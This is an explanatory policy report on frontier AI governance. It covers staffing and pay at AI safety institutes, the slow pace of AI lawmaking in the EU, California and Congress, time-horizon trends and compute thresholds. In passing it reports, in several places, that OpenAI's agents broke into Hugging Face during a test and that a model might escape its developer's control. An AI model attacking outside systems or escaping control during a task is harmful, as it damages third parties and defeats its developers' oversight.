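Gains on company stock can be much larger than a salary. Anthropic's staff held options at an average price of $2.91 a share, and the company planned to list in November at $83. An employee with 10,000 average options would have a paper gain of about $800,000, roughly four years' pay at the top of the General Schedule. Outside estimates of how many people have become rich this way vary a lot, because the filing doesn't show how the stock is distributed. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million of stock that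 they fully owned.

Some recruits willing to sell their equity would be unable to. Anthropic's listing terms let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. OpenAI is not listed, and Dagens PS reports that its staff can in practice sell only in special sales to investors. A recruit could instead avoid all work on the former employer's models, but there are so few frontier developers that this would rule out a large part of the job.

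Having worked at a developer can count against someone. The White House removed CAISI's director in April after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor resigned after three months. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was doing both jobs.

### Job security and departures

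Federal jobs used to offer security in return for lower pay. A recent notice for a technical post at CAISI says new staff may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The agency can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition.

The experience of CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, shows what happens when that job security is lost. CISA had 3,300 staff in January 2025 and 2,389 by March 2026. That month, its parent department was five weeks into a funding shutdown, and only about 40% of CISA's workforce was allowed to keep working. The acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that six highly technical specialists had given notice on a single day, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*.

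CISA then planned to hire 300 people to fill some of the gaps. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that members of Congress have asked for an inquiry because they know little about how the agency replaced the lost knowledge. A higher pay ceiling would not have prevented most of these departures, because some staff had lost their jobs in cuts and others were working without full pay.

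Governments could also draw on universities, but academics are leaving for the developers. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) describe friends and colleagues who have given up posts at Stanford, the University of Texas and elsewhere. They worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Part of their argument is that people inside a developer use models months ahead of anything the public can use, so an expert who stays outside gradually knows less about the frontier.

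By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists describes senior industry researchers looking for university jobs at far lower salaries because they want to choose their own problems and publish the results. Both accounts rely on general observation rather than counts of how many people have moved each way. They are compatible if the people who leave companies care mostly about research freedom. In that case, a government that can offer such freedom would benefit.

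### What governments have tried

The UK has gone furthest in changing its hiring rules. British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, but it lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. UK AISI gave the Commission evidence in 2024 that it had to work fast and could not find the skills elsewhere in government. In response, the Commission granted "class approvals", which let the institute fill certain types of post without a full competition each time.

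The approvals required UK AISI to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and to report regularly on the people it hired. The Commission publishes every senior-level exception it approves, which reduces the risk of favouritism. It approved a small number of posts at first and allowed more as the institute's reporting improved. It has since extended the method to other organisations.

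This and the technical allowance seem to have worked for recruitment. By its own account, UK AISI has the largest technical team working on AI safety and security in any government. Developers also credit the institute in their system cards with finding vulnerabilities, which suggests that the team is capable. Keeping people has been harder. UK AISI has advertised for an official to lead its work on pay and retention, which it describes as top priorities for its leaders and problems they are still trying to solve.

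In the United States, CAISI can use direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates. An agency qualifies when it has a "severe shortage of candidates", a phrase that appears in CAISI's job notice. OPM has approved direct hiring for technical AI jobs until 2028. The America First Policy Institute judges that direct hiring makes it easier to choose among applicants, but that attracting suitable applicants is the harder problem.

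Governments can also ask for only a year or two of someone's career. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The administration already has a larger scheme of this kind, the US Tech Force, which places groups of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, or about 35 for each place.

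That number shows that many people with technical interests would consider public service, but registering an interest takes little effort, and it's unclear how many of them could evaluate a frontier model. Short terms also make testing harder. UK AISI needed five months to build its hardest simulated attack, so someone on a one-year appointment could spend nearly half their term on a single test. The institute expects its director to stay for at least three years, though it can't enforce this.

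Secondments let an agency borrow someone who keeps their old job. The main American scheme, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows the agency and the home employer to share the cost. It covers universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres but excludes profit-making companies, where much of the relevant expertise is. As academics leave for industry, the scheme has fewer people to draw on. LawAI suggests extending it to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. Those safeguards would have to be strong, because a developer's employee could test their own company's model, or a rival's, before going back.

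LawAI finds faults in two other ways for agencies to bring in outside experts. Agencies can hire consultants from private companies, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do, which is a problem when an agency wants more people to run the same tests. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, places fewer limits on the work but offers no way to share the cost, so the recruit has to accept the full drop in pay.

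For emergencies, LawAI proposes a national reserve corps of experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. The government would vet and clear them in advance, train them together and call them up within days. The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. The institute suggests a $100 million pilot in the Pentagon. Both reserves are only proposals, so there is no evidence yet of how many experts would join or how quickly they would come.

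A reserve would help when several models arrived at once. A member who could work 130 days a year could take part in at least four reviews, since the executive order allows 30 days for each. But a reserve could not easily replace permanent staff in designing tests beforehand and remembering how earlier models behaved. Members who still worked for a developer would also have the same conflicts of interest as other recruits from industry.

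The Federation of American Scientists proposes avoiding the civil service rules by creating a federally funded research centre for AI. A private body runs such a centre under a long-term arrangement with a government department, so the centre can set its own pay and hire more freely. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds Mars rovers, works this way. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up.

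Freedom to pay more helps little without a bigger budget. The federation gives the example of the Software Engineering Institute, which works for the US military and has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per person, including overheads, or little more than half of IFP's figure for a member of CAISI's staff. A new AI centre with that budget per person could not pay close to what developers offer, even if its rules allowed it.

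### Whether more money would be enough

More money would fix part of the problem. CAISI can't employ 100 testers on $10 million at salaries they would accept, and Kratsios, speaking for an administration that has held CAISI's budget flat, agreed that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". The centre's budget is tiny by federal standards. IFP compares its own $84 million estimate to the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

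UK AISI has done better at recruiting without offering higher salaries. Its top technical offer of £145,000 is about $189,000, slightly less than the US government could already pay under the General Schedule. It recruits in London, where OpenAI's average salary is several times higher, yet it has filled more than 100 technical posts. It offers researchers early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power, freedom to choose research projects and the chance to publish. CAISI also has early access to models, but the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments, which removes one of the main attractions for researchers who might otherwise go to a university.

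Part of the British success may have other causes. London has fewer jobs at frontier developers than San Francisco, so a researcher who wants to stay in London has less choice. UK AISI also has far more money than CAISI, and a larger team is probably more attractive to join. UK AISI still struggles to retain staff, which suggests that some people will take a large pay cut for two or three years but not for a whole career.

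Matching developers' full pay would be expensive, and a government would have to raise its offers whenever the companies' share prices rose. Doubling the salaries of all 184 people at a fully funded CAISI would bring them to about what a new PhD can get in industry and would add roughly $36 million a year, before any extra pension costs. Congress could easily find that amount, but CAISI could not pay it out under the present limit on total pay. Congress would have to change the limit, or OPM would have to use critical position pay for a whole organisation. Recruits would still face the same clearances and restrictions on stock.

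## How long it takes to make and change a rule

Congress could lift the limit on CAISI's pay, but it has yet to pass any law on frontier AI. The European Union has passed one, and the process took more than five years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce its rules on frontier models in August 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the Commission could fine a developer.

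### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Gary Marchant argues that new technologies are developing ever faster while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often gridlocked, agencies struggle to finish regulations, and court cases drag on. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under hardly any.

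An American food law shows how long an outdated rule can last. In 1958, when carcinogens seemed rare, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in some animal test at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts repeatedly ruled that only Congress could change the law, and Congress did not update it until 1996. Courts can also be slow. When an appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged monopoly abuses in 2001, it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which it said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

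Legislating earlier would not necessarily help, because while a technology is new and still easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, made this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design anyone could have changed in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that change becomes harder because technologies grow dependent on one another, so altering one means altering many.

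Politics adds to the difficulty. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a technology attracts groups that have an interest in its survival and obstruct controls. Frontier AI already has many people with such an interest. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that more than 1 billion people regularly used the company's products (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

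Frontier AI only partly fits the dilemma. A developer can still withdraw a single closed model quickly, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department ordered it to in June, but it is much harder to reverse how much users and businesses depend on AI in general. Governments also have some knowledge at the start. Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that most technologies lie somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. For example, UK AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability early enough for ministers to warn businesses a week after the announcement. It is harder to predict a model escaping its developer's control.

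Collingridge's best-known remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. He had technologies in mind, but the advice applies equally well to laws. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some prediction of future mistakes. A legislature has a similar problem. Making a rule easier to change gives companies less certainty, and the legislature has to decide how easy to make it before knowing how often the rule will need changing.

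### The EU AI Act

The EU law took so long partly because its subject changed while legislators were still writing it.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament votes to add duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal |
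| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Postponed duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Postponed duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The Indian Express reports that the original proposal dealt with applications such as facial recognition, and that legislators revised it to cover general-purpose models. They reached the deal of December 2023 only about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The Commission then had to wait another 32 months before it could enforce the new duties, about half the total time since its proposal. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, blames the politicians: "Their goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later."

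By the time enforcement began, the technology had changed again. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament adopted the Act "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do". The law's supporters reply that they designed it to evolve. It lets regulators demand information, send in outside experts and order fixes, and none of these powers depends on a particular kind of model. The exemption for research and testing before release suits current technology much less well, because an AI agent can now attack another company during a test.

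The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than frontier models themselves. The first of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed that date by 16 months and took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025. The EU can therefore change its AI law in about eight months, at least when enough governments want to relax it.

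The postponement was partly due to delays in the technical standards that companies needed. The Indian Express also cites shifting priorities and fears that regulation would make Europe less competitive with the United States and China.

### California's two attempts

California moved faster than the EU, even though its governor vetoed the first bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill passed both houses in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that the size of a model was a poor guide to its danger and that a law for such a young technology had to be adaptable, though he also said the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

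Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. Wiener used the report to rewrite SB 53, a narrower bill he introduced in January. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed Wiener's first bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, about 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill.

After the extra year, California had a law that its governor would sign, but it was weaker than the first bill. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and does not let the state stop a dangerous release. The state's experience also suggests that the pacing problem is worse in some places than others. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months. One party controlled both houses and the governor's office, and most of the country's frontier developers were in the state, so California's legislature had advantages that Congress lacks.

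### Three bills and no votes in Congress

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), Representatives Trahan and Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, about two months after they began writing it. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal duties on the largest developers.

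The draft was so broad that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Saxena reports that eleven bills containing most of the draft, on subjects such as research funding and teacher training, cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions went to a different committee as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. By mid-September none of these bills had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," said Obernolte, who still hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

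The elections of 3 November then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

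By 4 December her bill had two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. AP reported that day that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The new majority will also have to decide which committees will handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take business away from them, and that senators have not decided whether to create their own committee.

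The new Democratic majorities may not speed up lawmaking, because Trump can veto any bill they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan openings in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

A quickly written bill can also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the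 bill might not have covered it.

### How far models advance in the meantime

One way to estimate how much AI advances during these delays is to compare models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, which usually uses a 50% success rate, measured a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

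Estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles depend on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days since 2024. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) later estimated 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Seven months and four months are therefore reasonable slow and fast cases.

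If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a 24-month delay and becomes 64 times as long. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and becomes about 11 times as long. So if a model could do one day's work when a legislature started on a rule, its successors could do about 11 or 64 days' work by the time the legislature finished, depending on the doubling time.

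| Interval | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most of its measures | 18 | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| California, from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 in force | 23 | 10-fold | 54-fold |
| Any two-year delay | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| EU, from the deal on the Act to enforcement for frontier models | 32 | 24-fold | 256-fold |

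These figures assume that the trend continues, which is now hard to check. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by spring 2026.

A time horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software work, whereas making a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. Defenders can use better models too. A 50% success rate matters more for some crimes than for others, since a hacker can usually retry a failed break-in easily. Danger can also increase suddenly, because a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack may do little harm until a small improvement lets it finish the last one. A legislature therefore can't use the time horizon to judge how much harm a two-year delay would do.

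The harm done by slow rulemaking also depends on what the rule contains. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents works the same way however capable the model is. A statute that named a particular test would go out of date much sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved UK AISI's hardest simulated attack the first time the institute used it.

### Faster ways to revise a rule

Legislators can reduce this problem by putting lasting duties in the statute and leaving the details to rules that are easier to change. In its 1990 air pollution law, the US Congress instead tied a series of increasingly strict duties to the existing limit for ozone, even though the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

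The EU's main tool for changing details is the delegated act, which lets the Commission amend parts of a law without a new round of legislation. The Commission can use one to change the amount of training compute at which the AI Act's strictest duties apply. The Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is much faster than passing the Act was, but it leaves elected politicians with only a veto. The Commission can also change only the details that legislators chose in advance. It probably could not use a delegated act to end the exemption for testing before release, because that would change the scope of the law.

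The EU's AI Act sets out broad duties for frontier developers, and a code of practice describes how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with companies, academics and campaigners between September 2024 and July 2025, finishing about ten weeks after the legal deadline. Revising the code doesn't require a vote in Parliament, but the EU gives up some of its power to compel developers because signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, so the Commission has to judge by other means whether Meta complies with the Act. Developers also help to write the guidance that officials will later use to assess them.

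Technical standards go into more detail than laws on matters such as how to test a system or keep its records. Engineers from industry write much of them, so a government gets expertise it lacks but depends on their timetable. The EU planned to have standards ready before its duties for high-risk AI systems began. The standards were late, and this became a reason to delay the law.

In the United States, Congress usually leaves the details to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, responds to them and gives reasons that can survive a challenge in court. This process catches mistakes and gives outsiders a say, but it can take years. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, which would leave little time for comments or corrections. An agency can also issue a "direct final rule" without first asking for comments and withdraw it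 if anyone objects seriously, but this works only for uncontroversial rules. American courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws in 2024, which gives agencies another reason to be careful.

Some laws require regular reviews. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Regulators had more power over the state's 1990 requirement for carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles. They reviewed it every two years and repeatedly delayed or revised it. The requirement survived because of these changes, but carmakers had less reason to invest in meeting a deadline that they might persuade regulators to move.

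A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. The Great American AI Act would have ended both its transparency and audit duties and its freeze on state laws after three years. An expiry date forces Congress to revisit the subject, but if Congress is gridlocked, protections that still work will lapse. Letting the freeze expire at the same time reduces that risk, because states could legislate again. Companies would still have three years to decide whether they prefer the federal duties or the state laws.

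Emergency orders are the fastest tool. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, long before most of the bill's other measures took effect, according to Hashim and colleagues. But such an order is likely to be broader than necessary unless officials already know which model or practice to stop, and it can lack a public explanation. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks through informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

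None of these tools is both fast and comprehensive, so a combination would probably work better than any one alone. A statute could require developers to test for a list of dangers, let an agency update the tests without new legislation, and limit emergency halts to a few weeks unless the agency published its reasons. But legislators would first have to pass that statute, and the agency would need people who could write the tests.

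### Laws that already apply

Sceptics of new AI laws argue that existing laws already cover some of the harm AI can cause. Breaking into a computer was illegal long before AI agents existed, and courts can hold a careless company liable for damage without waiting for Congress to define frontier AI. General rules like these avoid much of the pacing problem, because what counts as reasonable care changes with what the technology can do.

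But general laws fit frontier AI imperfectly. American computer crime law generally requires intent, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer was careless, but most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which suggests that its sponsors do not think existing law reliably does so. General laws also act mainly after harm has occurred. The prospect of damages may make a developer more careful, but it does not let a government test a model before release.

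Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that existing laws are inadequate but trace the problem to earlier decisions. They borrow the idea of technical debt from software, where programmers save time with shortcuts that make every later change harder. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" in the same way, by governing new technologies with laws written for other purposes. Using export controls to suspend an AI model is a recent example.

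They trace this debt back to the 1960s and 1970s. In 1973 a government committee proposed a code for handling personal data that would ban secret databases and let people correct their records. Congress adopted those principles the following year, but only for federal agencies. Both parties then turned towards deregulation, and Congress passed narrow privacy laws instead of a general one. It passed one of them, which protects video rental records, only after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. When the internet became commercial in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission had to fill the gap with its general powers over unfair and deceptive conduct.

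The debt matters for frontier AI because popular proposals depend on laws and agencies that do not exist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a government agency. AI has no equivalent law or agency. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests and transparency, promote competition and protect data. The agency would then already exist when the next technology arrived.

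Regulatory debt explains a good deal about the United States but less about the pacing problem in general. The EU has much less of it. A general privacy law has been in force there since 2018, and the EU passed broad rules for online platforms in 2022, yet its AI Act took more than five years to reach enforcement for frontier models. Older technology laws also barely address an agent that breaks out of a test. An established American agency might still have saved time, because Congress could have given it new duties instead of arguing over who should hold them.

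Creating such an agency now would take longer than passing a law on frontier AI alone, since it would involve more industries, more committees and more opponents. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for just a few frontier companies may be necessary today. Congress could pass those rules first and create the agency afterwards, but Ramzanali and Lenhart warn that each narrow fix adds to the debt.

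## Deciding which models and companies a rule covers

If Congress passes a law for only a few frontier companies, it will have to define which ones. Ideally the law would cover any developer that trains a dangerous model. But nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous until it has been tested, and developers need to know before then whether they must run the tests, protect the model from theft or notify a regulator. Legislators therefore use proxy thresholds, which are legal triggers based on something easy to measure, such as training compute or revenue.

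| Law, order or bill | What brings a model or developer under it |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or designation by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if the developer also has over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for developers that have trained the most powerful models |
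| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Duties that depend on what a system can do |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | A high enough score on a hacking benchmark, as judged by the director of the NSA |

Compute is easy to measure, and it also lets lawmakers spare small developers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a high compute threshold exempts them automatically because they can't afford such large training runs.

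### Counting training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts with the formula C = 6ND. C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model trains on. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per token. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only those.

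Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost twice the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of California's. The same model would have to be trained on more than 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

An outsider can check a developer's figure for training compute against the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week carries out 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, about 5,300 chips would need ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company renting out the chips could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. But regulators still rely on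 the figures that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and a developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to confirm its figures.

Executive Order 14110 also required reports on large computing clusters, including those able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. A government that tracks such clusters can therefore anticipate a large training run, but not what the run will produce.

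Deciding which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They argued in 2024 that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that counting it would force developers to re-measure every new version. The EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (training text that another model writes).

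Later training has since become a larger share of total training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates of 10 to 20%. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and later training makes up 1% of the total, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold. If later training makes up 20%, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

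Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several more questions, such as whether work lost when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point counts toward the total, and whether all use of a model becomes training if the model keeps learning after release. They think legislators could answer these questions, but that states might answer them differently, so that a model is covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers would also have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold, and regulators would have to spend time auditing those totals.

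### How a fixed line drifts

Training methods improve, so the same capability takes less compute each year. Suppose a worrying capability, such as planning a cyberattack unaided, takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The table shows how many it would take in later years if that number fell 3-fold or 6-fold a year.

| Years from now | Compute needed, falling 3-fold a year | Compute needed, falling 6-fold a year |
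|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

In either case, a developer could soon build the capability without reaching California's threshold. The capability would also fall below the EU's threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate or 15 months at the faster one.

Nobody knows well how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that it had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about 4-fold a year. The Epoch study measured how well models predict ordinary text, and the compute needed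 for hacking or biology may fall at a different speed.

A fixed threshold that misses dangerous models because of these efficiency gains also catches more ordinary ones as computing grows. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4-fold a year from 2010. At that rate, the largest training run becomes 64 times as large in three years. They also estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that 10²⁵ operations cost roughly $7 million in 2024, and cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, the cost would fall to about $3 million by the end of 2026.

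A regulator that wants the threshold to track danger therefore has a reason to lower it, while one that wants to cover only a few rich companies has a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves, and possibly more slowly. If better models help defenders as much as attackers, or if society learns to cope with a capability, a model that was worrying two years ago may no longer be.

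A legislature could instead make the threshold rise automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. That would keep the number of covered developers small, but dangerous capabilities would fall below the threshold sooner than they would with a fixed one. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third, a capability that starts exactly at the threshold will need only one-twelfth of the new threshold a year later. A rising threshold makes sense if the main worry is new capabilities that nobody has studied, but it works badly if the worry is a known capability that more and more people can afford.

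SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, got a moving threshold of this kind almost by accident. Critics complained that 10²⁶ operations would become cheap, so legislators added a second condition that the computing must cost at least $100 million. As chips got cheaper, $100 million would have bought more operations, so the bill would have covered only larger and larger training runs.

### The EU's unrevised line

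Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. But *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September 2026, more than two years after the Act became law.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later it still had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold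 a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, though estimates put a few others above it. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, now expects hundreds within a few years, and says in UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* that it is unclear how the Commission will supervise them. The same report says the Commission had sent information requests to about 30 AI companies by 1 September. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

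*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. This would let the unit concentrate on the largest models, but it would also exempt models such as the one with 200 billion active parameters above, regardless of their capabilities. Procedure probably doesn't explain the delay, because a delegated act takes only months. The Commission would have to decide whether it wants to find dangerous models or limit the number it supervises, while leaving companies enough certainty to plan.

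### Capable models below the line

The case for counting compute depends on bigger training runs producing more capable models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited governments because large runs needed scarce chips and energy, which officials could track, and because researchers could roughly predict a model's capability from the size of its run.

That link weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

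The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar method for R1, which came close to o1 on mathematics and coding in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek had reported that R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for that training, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's.

Even the leading American developers do not always use more compute for each new model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more by improving a smaller model with later training, and it expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

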